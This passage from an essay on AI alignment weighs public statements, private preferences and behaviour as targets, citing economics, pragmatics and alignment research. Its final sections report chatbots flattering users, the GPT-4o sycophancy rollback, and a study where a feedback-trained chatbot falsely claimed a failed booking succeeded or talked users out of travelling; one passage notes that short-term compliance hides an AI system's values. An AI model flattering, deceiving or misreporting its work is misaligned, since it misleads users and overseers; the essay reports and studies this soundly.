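Impartial language can hide an unfair aim without changing it much. In Elster's account, Yale wanted to admit fewer Jewish students in the 1920s. After a scandal at Harvard, officials at Yale avoided open quotas and adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which they expected to reduce admissions from New York. A Jewish applicant from Milwaukee could benefit from this policy, so hypocrisy softened it slightly. But a model trained on the university's statements would learn only that Yale valued students from many places. Elster adds that literacy requirements for voters were at times a pretext for keeping Black people or Catholics out of politics.

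Sometimes the audience demands cruelty. Elster mentions that American town meetings occasionally led to witch hunts. In revolutionary Paris, roll-call votes let people circulate lists of the deputies who had opposed radical measures.

Only a few people may be applying the pressure. Elster suggests that a small number of sincerely impartial people can lead many others to imitate them, and a small number of fanatics could presumably do the same. In a council of 100 members, for example, 10 might want to bar migrants from public housing, rate the policy at 8 and punish anyone who disagrees. If the other 90 privately rate it at 3 but also say 8, the record shows a unanimous 8, while the average private rating is 3.5.

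Defenders of public statements could accept only those made to a mixed audience, where cruel speakers would have to face the people they want to exclude. This helps less if those people have no vote or are too frightened to attend. Developers could also check each statement for fairness before accepting it, but then the fairness test determines the target, and it hardly matters whether the statement was public.

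A stronger reply is that social pressure can shape private preferences too. Elster's example is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Tenants who have never had secure housing may likewise tell themselves that they don't much want it. A system that looked behind their public statements could find a private preference shaped by the same unfair conditions. This weakens the case for serving private preferences, but it doesn't make a cruel public statement a good target.

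### What others can hold her to

The argument from commitment doesn't depend on the audience being wise. If the candidate tells voters that she will vote for the rent cap, and they choose her over a rival who would reliably have voted for it, they have given something up because she invited them to trust her, so they are entitled to her vote. She can't excuse herself by saying that she was privately at 5 when she spoke, because then anyone could escape a promise by never having meant it.

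What she prefers is therefore a separate question from what others can hold her to, and the same fact can affect the two answers differently.

| New fact | What she prefers | What others can hold her to |
|---|---|---|
| Her diary shows that she never meant the promise | The 8 was misleading | The promise still stands |
| She changes her mind after the election | Her preference changes | The promise stands until voters release her |
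| Someone threatened her into promising | The 8 may be misleading | The promise has little or no force |

An AI system may need both kinds of information. If the candidate asks an assistant to draft a speech supporting the amendment that weakens the cap, a good assistant would remind her of her promise. A system that forecasts a secret ballot can't assume she will vote as she promised, and also has to consider how often politicians keep their word. Commitments also let people judge politicians without guessing at their motives. Markovits, in *The Politics of Sincerity*, argues that the search for sincerity distracts people from more important concerns, including whether political statements are true and what they mean ethically.

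Respecting commitments doesn't require taking every word literally, because people can hold a speaker only to what they could reasonably take her to mean. If everyone knows that candidates add 3 points, a candidate who says 8 commits herself to no more than she would by saying 5 where nobody exaggerates. A literal learner would then overstate both her commitment and her preference. A promise to vote for a named bill leaves much less room for exaggeration.

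Most of the statements used to train AI systems contain no promise. A reviewer who gives a kettle five stars is answerable for the accuracy of the review, but has not promised to like the kettle. A rater who marks one response as better owes the developer an honest judgement. If the rater misreports that judgement, the argument from commitment gives the developer no reason to accept the mark. Defenders of public statements can still make the separate argument that correcting people's stated preferences without asking them is paternalistic.

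### Standards that people could agree on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against using anyone's preferences as the target, public or private, because preferences change over time, depend on the setting and on other people, and are sometimes morally unacceptable. It proposes aligning each system with standards suited to its role, which the affected people would negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant would live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting the user's values, admitting that some choices have no clear answer, and refusing to harm others.

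Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe that RLHF already works partly in this way. A rater who picks the more helpful response applies a standard of helpfulness, which may differ from what the rater would enjoy. In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. This tells the developer what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show that the model should produce the stories, because authors have a claim too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

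This supports part of the case for the 8. If AI systems should follow standards that people can justify to each other, the candidate's unspoken reluctance has no automatic authority, and the reasons she gives in public matter a good deal. But the 8 would not be the target either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the preferences developers collect as information about what matters, and they warn that oppressive norms can shape what people want. They ask for agreement under fair conditions, preferably on grounds nobody could reasonably reject, and something the candidate said to please a crowd falls well short of that.

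Private preferences also matter when people haven't reached an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that systems could then follow the norms people would agree on, but working these out requires some idea of what each side would gain. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which proposes less demanding approximations to such agreements, assumes that their purpose is mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. Exaggeration would distort that measure. If tenants say 10 but are privately at 7, and landlords honestly say 2, a system that splits the difference arrives at 6 instead of the 4.5 that their private ratings would have given, so the tenants gain by exaggerating.

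### Turning public statements into rules for a model

Collective Constitutional AI, the project in which Americans voted on rules for a chatbot, comes close to accepting public statements in practice. Huang and colleagues didn't try to work out whether participants privately meant what they wrote, but they did remove duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements, leaving 275 of 1,127. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they matched that number. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They acknowledge that these steps required judgement and could have distorted what the public wanted.

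The case for accepting public statements fits the project because participants were proposing rules for a system that other people would use. A rule on impartiality may still be a good rule even if someone supported it only to seem fair-minded.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. One of the two opinion groups was nearly twice as large as the other, and multiplying their levels of agreement limits the majority's power to some extent. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and half of the smaller one has the backing of about 79 per cent of everyone, yet it scores only about 0.48, well below the cutoff. But a statement that nearly everyone in both groups supports still gets in, even if the few who oppose it are the people it would hurt.

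Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

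That model also matched the survey answers of every American political group less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably due to the rules on impartiality. Following rules that people endorse can therefore make a model's answers less like theirs.

The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. If a tenant asked for a leaflet praising the rent cap, the rule about assisting users would conflict with the one about being as unbiased as possible, and the participants' votes don't determine which should take priority.

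## The case for looking behind the statement to the private preference

Suppose a parliament asks an AI system to find the rent policy its members could most happily live with. If the system takes the candidate's stated 8 literally, it will propose a stricter cap than she wants and give members who exaggerate more influence than members who don't. In the council where 10 members frightened the other 90 into agreeing with them, such a system would bar migrants from public housing, although those 90 privately rate that policy at 3. People who would aim at the candidate's private 5 argue that satisfying a preference is worthwhile because somebody has it, and she doesn't have the preference she stated.

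### Manifest and true preferences

In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi gave a general argument for looking past what people appear to want. As a utilitarian, he wanted society to satisfy people's preferences, and his principle of "preference autonomy" makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for that person. But he also thought that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, which he explained by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those shown in someone's behaviour, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice.

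Harsanyi counted only true preferences, and among those he excluded any that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He held that our moral duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count.

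These reasons concern error and ill will, but preference autonomy extends quite easily to insincerity. Correcting an insincere statement intrudes less on the candidate than correcting a mistake, because it defers to her judgement as it stands. Somebody only has to find out what she already thinks, rather than work out what she would think if she knew more.

However, Harsanyi's theory would not always treat the 5 as her true preference. If the candidate would move to 7 after reading the evidence on rents, the theory counts 7 as her true preference. If she is at 5 partly because she despises renters, Harsanyi would exclude the influence of that contempt. Saying 8 also serves her real desire to win votes. An assistant that drafts her speeches should take that desire into account, but a system that designs housing policy shouldn't mistake it for a wish for a stricter cap.

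### Working back from words to preferences

Anyone who aims at the 5 has to estimate it. Let t be the candidate's private rating, m what she says and a the audience she says it to. If the choice of audience tells the listener nothing by itself, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(t \mid m, a) \propto P(t) \times P(m \mid t, a)$$

The first factor is how common a rating of t was among such candidates before she spoke. The second is the chance that someone with that rating would say m to that audience.

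Suppose half of all candidates have a private rating of 5 and half have a private rating of 8. At a tenants' rally, 90 per cent of those at 8 say 8, and so do 60 per cent of those at 5. At a landlords' dinner, where an 8 is unwelcome, 50 per cent of those at 8 say 8, and so do 5 per cent of those at 5. A candidate who says 8 at the rally therefore has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, chance of being sincere. The last two rows of the table assume that, given a candidate's private rating, what she says at one event doesn't affect what she says at the other.

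| What the candidate says | Chance that she is privately at 8 |
|---|---|
| 8 to tenants | 60% |
| 8 to landlords | 91% |
| 8 to tenants and 8 to landlords | 94% |
| 8 to tenants and a lower number to landlords | 44% |

The chance that a candidate's public statement is sincere also depends heavily on how many candidates privately hold that position. If only a fifth are privately at 8, a candidate who says 8 at the rally has a 27 per cent chance of being sincere.

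I invented nothing about human psychology to get these results except the percentages, and a real corrector needs a source for them.

Cognitive scientists derive such percentages from Rational Speech Act models, which build a listener in stages. A literal listener considers only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words by predicting how the literal listener will react. A pragmatic listener then asks which facts and aims would have led that speaker to choose those words.

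The basic version of the framework assumes that speakers only want to inform. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) reports that Goodman and Stuhlmüller, two of the framework's developers, saw this assumption of cooperation as its most limiting idealisation. The paper therefore adds a setting for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, modelled a milder conflict. Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann may want to inform him, to make him feel good and to come across well herself. Bob has to infer her opinion of the poem, s, together with φ, the weight she gives to informing him over being kind. On hearing the words w, he uses

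$$P(s, \varphi \mid w) \propto P(w \mid s, \varphi) \times P(s) \times P(\varphi)$$

If Ann says the poem is "terrible", Bob can be fairly sure that she disliked it, because she wouldn't say that to be kind. If she says it is "amazing", either she loved it or she is being kind, and he can't easily tell which.

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues told 202 people what a speaker really thought, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants then chose what she would say from eight phrases. When she disliked the work and wanted to be both informative and kind, they often chose indirect phrases such as "it wasn't terrible". The model with all three motives explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than the next best version. Even when the speaker wanted to be informative, the fitted weight was 0.62 on how she came across and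 0.36 on informing. Audience effects can therefore be large even when nobody is trying to deceive. However, the experiment tested how people choose words, not how well listeners infer what the speaker really thinks.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, fitted the same model to language models' answers in the same kind of scenes, with opinions from one to five stars. They tested systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that newer ones have since replaced. Versions that reasoned before answering chose phrases that projected more concern for informing and less for kindness, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also followed two small open models, Qwen and Llama, through preference training. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

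Both studies could estimate what speakers cared about because the researchers had specified what the speakers thought. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a similar earlier result. A listener who knows what was said can work out the speaker's likely goals from the truth, or the likely truth from the speaker's goals. A developer reading an old speech often knows neither the truth nor the speaker's goals.

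### Two explanations for the same 8

If a candidate who privately prefers 8 and an exaggerating candidate who privately prefers 5 would both always say 8, hearing 8 doesn't change the odds between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because two explanations predict the same data. The 8 at the rally was informative only because we assumed that 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would say it. Somebody would have to learn those percentages from evidence other than the speeches.

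Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a related result about behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the person wanted. An observer sees only the actions, so even one who could predict her every move would learn nothing about her wants without some assumption about how she plans.

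Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and found that some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. They argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer than these because it has to specify in detail how people go wrong. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both what the person wants and how she pursues it. A candidate who wants the rent cap and pursues it competently behaves just like one who hates it and always does the opposite of what would serve her.

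To infer what people privately prefer, observers need assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. They don't think this makes the task hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

The theorem applies to actions in general, including speech, so a habit of adding 3 points can count as part of the planner. It poses the same problem for inferring preferences from votes and purchases. Someone correcting for exaggeration could make the modest assumption that candidates shade their views towards their audience, not away from it. That rules out the reversed twin but doesn't determine the size of the exaggeration.

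### Evidence that can separate them

One way to estimate how much the candidate shades her view is to compare what she tells opposed audiences. If she says 8 to tenants and 2 to landlords, she was insincere with at least one group, unless she changed her mind in between. If she shades her view equally for both, her private view is the midpoint, 5. But if she needs the landlords less and shades her view by only 1 point for them, she will tell them 4, and the midpoint will be 6, though her view is still 5.

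She may also be honest with one group. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, models a speaker who needs to persuade only some of her listeners, such as a candidate who needs a majority. The speaker can gain credibility by telling some listeners the truth while lying to others. If the candidate told landlords 5 and tenants 8, and was honest with one group, her private preference would be 5 or 8, not the midpoint of 6.5. Comparing the two statements also assumes that she expected neither group to hear what she told the other, because expecting to be overheard would have changed her incentives.

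A developer can estimate how much people exaggerate in public by comparing their public answers with anonymous ones. If a group of candidates averages 8 on stage and 5 on an anonymous questionnaire, the estimated exaggeration is 3 points on average. This assumes that the candidates trust the anonymity and don't expect the results to affect policy. Some surveys hide individual answers further with list experiments, which ask people only how many items on a list they agree with.

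People may perform for themselves when nobody is watching. In *Political Identity*, Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues offered Pakistani men a US government payment, worth about a fifth of a day's wage, for anonymously ticking a box to thank that government. Between a quarter and a third refused. According to Yuchtman, one of the team, fewer refused when they expected others to see the refusal. Some of these men were evidently more willing to express anti-American feeling in private than in public, so a correction that assumed an audience always encourages such displays would have adjusted their answers in the wrong direction.

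The refusals are good evidence partly because they cost money. Harsanyi also treated sacrifice as evidence of what people want. He wrote that if someone has risked his life to get a university education, we can be reasonably sure that it matters a great deal to him. For the candidate, a large donation to a tenants' charity would be better evidence than a speech, unless she made it for the publicity. A developer would also have to allow for her income, because the same sum is a smaller sacrifice for a rich candidate than for a poor one.

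### Whether it is safer to take people literally

All these methods can leave a developer with a wrong model of the speaker. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot that learns a person's objective by watching her does worse when it mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal person pursues the objective, while a pedagogic person acts so as to teach it. In one example, the robot knows that walking on pavement is always allowed but not whether walking on grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. It puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes she is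 literal, but becomes certain if it assumes she is teaching. That certainty is far too strong if she was in fact literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that assume each. Then

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$$

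The first and last steps hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a person who adapts to a literal robot does so to improve their shared payoff. A robot therefore never does better by mistaking a literal person for a teacher than by mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. Even with these people, who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70 per cent of them fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected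 the literal robot's, but the mixture explained only part of the gap.

Improving the model's predictions of what people say would not necessarily improve its inferences about what they privately prefer. In a small example by Milli and Dragan, one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that a rival does, yet the rival is better at inferring the objectives behind it. Similarly, a model might predict speeches better because it estimates more accurately how often committed supporters use a phrase that nobody else uses. But the phrase already identifies its users as committed supporters, so a better estimate of its frequency doesn't help with the ambiguous cases.

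The theorem doesn't apply to the candidate, because she and her listener don't share a payoff. When she adapts to a literal listener, she gains and the listener loses, so the middle step of the proof fails. Suppose a share q of candidates add 3 points and the rest are honest. A literal learner then has an average squared error of 9q, and a learner that always subtracts 3 has an error of 9(1 − q). The literal learner has the lower error only if fewer than half of candidates exaggerate. If nobody can tell which candidates exaggerate, the best uniform correction is to subtract 3q points from every candidate. When q is 0.7, subtracting 2.1 points gives an error of about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for subtracting 3 and 6.3 for the literal learner.

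Research is mixed on how much small errors in a model of human behaviour distort the preferences inferred from it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed such cases, but argued that they are unlikely in practice. They proved that, under an assumption about how smoothly behaviour responds to preferences, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model. Their tests with simulated and human data supported this.

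A flat discount similarly keeps small errors small, since misjudging the exaggeration by 1 point puts the estimated preference off by 1 point. The proof by Hong and colleagues no longer applies near the top of the scale, where exaggerating candidates bunch together at 10.

### Language models as correctors

A developer with millions of statements would probably use a language model to judge the speakers' motives, and such models judge motives too charitably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how models and people explained a whistleblower's behaviour. The models rated duty and concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower. Their internal states were consistent with the low ratings for self-interest and harm, so those ratings did not hide a harsher judgement. A corrector built on such a model might well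 underestimate how much of the candidate's 8 is a bid for votes.

*PACIFIC* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model inferred personality traits from people's stated preferences. The model identified every high score on the traits tested but at most 40 per cent of the low scores, which indicate tendencies such as preferring routine to new experiences. The study attributes this to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, and suggests that RLHF introduced the bias. A model that assumes people have desirable traits would err in the same direction as speakers who want to look good.

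### Putting words in people's mouths

Correcting a statement also means overruling what a person says about her own mind, and better evidence can't fully answer that objection. If the system acts on 5 when the candidate said 8, and she protests that she meant the 8, it can treat her protest as more performance, so she has no way to prove it wrong. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the candidates who said 8 at the rally were sincere, so a system that subtracted 3 points from all of them would misrepresent most of them. The mistakes would also fall unevenly, because the estimate relies on what similar people usually think. If few landlords support rent caps, a landlord who sincerely supports them will look insincere.

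Defenders of correcting stated preferences can reply that a literal reading also rests on an assumption, that nobody exaggerates, and that listeners discount flattery and campaign talk every day without insulting anyone. These replies justify estimating the private preference, but not overriding a person who is available to answer. It is better to present the estimate to that person as a guess and let them change it.

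Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a procedure of this kind with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three versions, the system stated three inferences in plain language after each choice, for example about how much the person liked emotional films. Participants could accept or remove each inference in one version, and move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love" in the other. For the dilemmas, accepting or removing inferences raised the accuracy of predictions about other choices by 4.5 percentage points, and using the scale raised it by 2.3 points. For films, using the scale raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences did not improve it.

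People preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in every case, even the one where editing had not improved the predictions, so their approval is weak evidence that the system has understood them. It may still matter morally, since people have some claim to decide how a system describes them.

The participants in this study also had little reason to fake a taste in films, whereas the candidate has a reason to misstate her view of the rent cap. If her party can see the screen, she will change the 5 back to 8, and the developer will have collected another public statement. She needs to be able to contest the estimate in private and know that her answer won't reach voters, which nobody can arrange for a member of parliament who spoke in 1950.

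A system that accurately infers private preferences could also harm the people it is meant to help. In the council where 10 members punish dissent, a system that identified which of the other 90 privately disagreed would give the 10 a list of targets. Estimating only the council's average of 3.5 would be safer, and may be enough to choose a policy for the whole council.

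## The case for using behaviour instead of statements

Inferring that the candidate's private position is 5 from what she says in public requires a theory of how much she exaggerates to each audience. Her votes seem to need less interpretation, because in parliament she had to choose between versions of a bill, and her choice could become law. She could tell tenants that her position was 8 without giving anything up.

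Suppose no rent cap is 0 on the scale, the amended bill is 6 and the original bill is 9, and she votes for whichever option is closer to her own position. She votes for the amendment, so her position is below 7.5, the midpoint between 6 and 9. When the amendment fails, she votes for the original bill, so her position is above 4.5, the midpoint between 0 and 9. The middle of the range from 4.5 to 7.5 is 6.

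These votes rule out the 8 she announced at the rally, though her private 5 is still possible. Votes on other versions of the bill would narrow the range, whereas more speeches to the same crowd would only repeat the 8. Choices are informative because they force people to give something up. In a speech the candidate can support low rents, new building and lower taxes at once, but in a budget she has to trade one against another. Choices can also reveal preferences that people wouldn't think to mention, as when a shopper who says price doesn't matter always buys the cheapest coffee.

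### From shopping baskets to machine learning

The economist Paul Samuelson turned this idea into a theory in 1938, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists had explained purchases by utility, a quantity in the buyer's mind that nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted to start from the purchases themselves. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, her choice reveals that she prefers A. The main requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never buys B when she could afford A.

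For example, when apples cost £1 and loaves £2, she buys 4 apples and 3 loaves for £10, although 5 apples and 2 loaves would have cost £9. A week later, when apples cost £2 and loaves £1, she buys 5 apples and 2 loaves for £12, although her earlier basket would have cost £11. No fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases.

The axiom tests whether choices are consistent, so someone who performs consistently for an audience can pass. If the candidate always votes as her party wants, her votes may fit a single ranking perfectly, but that ranking could be her party's rather than her own.

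Inverse reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to machines. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell started from the behaviour and looked for a reward that would make it optimal. Too many rewards fit, since a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so they added criteria such as favouring rewards under which the observed actions clearly beat the alternatives.

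Later methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often, though not always. A common version gives option i, with reward r(i), the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r(i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(j)}}$$

where the sum covers all the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF.

Behaviour also has the same weakness as statements when somebody is watching. Suppose members of parliament support weakening amendments 88 per cent of the time when their party tells them to, but 50 per cent of the time when it leaves them free to choose. A learner would infer from the first group of votes that members value the amendments 2 points more than the original bills, and from the free votes that they value both equally. If the amendments are otherwise similar, the 2 points measure how much members value their party's approval. A learner that sees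 only votes, without knowing which were free, can't separate the two motives. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this problem.

### Whether motives are harder to fake than words

A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed learning human values by gathering a large dataset of people's preferences and predicting their judgements. The author replied that this would capture what people say they value, which social pressure distorts. Children learn what they are supposed to say, but they also have some built-in sense of what to aim for. The author thought that socialisation might affect these underlying motives too, but less than it affects what people say, because motives are "harder to fake".

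The author suggested that people in many past civilisations endorsed bad values because they feared censure. A commenter replied that many of them may simply have held those values, however terrible they look now. On this view, growing up in a society shapes people's motives more than it teaches them to pretend.

Neither side offered much evidence, and both could be partly right. If the candidate has talked herself into the 8 after forty rallies, she will vote like someone at 8. Using behaviour can remove lies from the data, but the data will still reflect any influence the audience has had on what people want.

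The author's claim is also about motives, not every action. The author recommended inferring people's goals by working back from their plans, instead of just predicting their behaviour. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* itself gives a reason to do this. Short-term compliance is useful to agents with very different values, so it is weak evidence of what any of them values. The essay makes this point about AI systems, but it also applies to an ambitious member of parliament who votes with her party for ten years because she hopes to become a minister.

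### Clicks also have an audience

Many people know that a recommendation algorithm tracks the songs they choose, so they may perform for it even when alone, though they seem to have less reason to perform than a politician does. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) analyses how 657 people used a music player, built for the study, in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened. A third group got no new information. The researchers also told half of all participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes.

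The player chose every song at random from the same pool, whatever participants did. Even so, people who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations raised the number of likes and dislikes by 3.6. It also led people to skip more songs within five seconds and to make 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause. The instructions hadn't mentioned those controls, which makes it less likely that participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

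The evidence on listening time was weaker. People who thought listening time mattered varied it more from song to song, as they would if they were trying to send a clearer signal, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Age made little consistent difference. Frequent users of music platforms responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations than occasional users, perhaps because they cared more about getting good ones.

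Rating more songs isn't dishonest, and most of these participants were probably trying to help the algorithm. But a developer who compared the groups without knowing what each had been told might conclude that one had stronger musical tastes. Nearly half of the participants also reported trying to influence recommendations in everyday life. Some said they kept separate accounts for different moods. Others said they ignored content they liked so that a platform wouldn't show them too much of it. Someone who skips a favourite song for this reason still likes the song, but the skip accurately reflects what she wants to hear next.

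### When people stay longer than they want to

Behaviour can mislead even when nobody is trying to influence the algorithm. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to benefit its users but observes only how much they use it. These users often act on impulse, against what they actually want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) divides such a user's decisions between a rational "system 2", which determines whether they start watching, and an impulsive "system 1", which determines how long they continue.

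Suppose someone considers each visit to a video app worth 12 minutes of her time. At first she stays for 5 minutes, so she gains the equivalent of 7. The platform then makes the videos harder to stop watching, and her visits grow to 8 minutes and then to 11. Her viewing time has more than doubled and the platform's figures have looked better every month, but her net gain has fallen to 1 minute. If the visits reach 13 minutes, they take more time than they are worth to her, and she deletes the app.

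Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, long sessions can have little value, and engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit. They also find that some changes to content increase both engagement and users' happiness. A platform therefore can't tell from viewing time alone whether it is serving people better.

The user could try to teach the algorithm what she wants. Shirali asks how far ahead she would have to plan for this to be worth it. Suppose tempting videos hold her for 20 minutes on average and useful ones for 5, and the algorithm maximises viewing time. Even if she opens every useful video, she has to open fewer than a quarter of the tempting ones for the useful ones to bring the platform more viewing time. Each time she skips a tempting video, she gives up a little enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

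Shirali proves that each kind of user has a critical planning horizon. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its goal. Giving users a way to signal strong disinterest that takes slight effort, such as an extra click that brings no benefit, shortens the critical horizon considerably. Such a click is more like a statement than like ordinary viewing, so this remedy relies partly on statements.

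*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets for 806 users from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and from a plain list of the latest tweets by accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both sets. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those picked by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the plain list. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent, compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political tweets.

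Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The study shows that a platform can't assume people would, on reflection, choose the tweets that attract clicks and replies. It doesn't prove that the stated preferences were the true ones, because some people may have been reluctant to tell researchers that they enjoy angry tweets.

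### Flattery that people reward

Chatbot developers run into the same conflict when they train on users' ratings. A thumbs-up is partly a statement, since it expresses a judgement, and partly behaviour, since people click it in passing without having to explain themselves.

The volunteers who proposed rules for Collective Constitutional AI wanted a chatbot to be objective and impartial, but people who compare responses often prefer ones that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset used to train chatbots. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. These people were not the volunteers, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone chose against a rule they had proposed.

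In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that when people asked for advice, 11 chatbots endorsed their actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the flattering responses as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Those responses also left them more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Tests by Shapira and colleagues show that reward models still had a bias towards agreement in 2026.

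In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI reported that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

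Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But a small trial suggested that users liked it, and the company relied on their reactions. It later described this as the wrong call. The testers' statements turned out to be a better guide here than the users' behaviour.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked it to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going. The user couldn't see the error, so a thumbs-up after the lie was sincere, and correcting for ratings given strategically or for an audience would not have helped.

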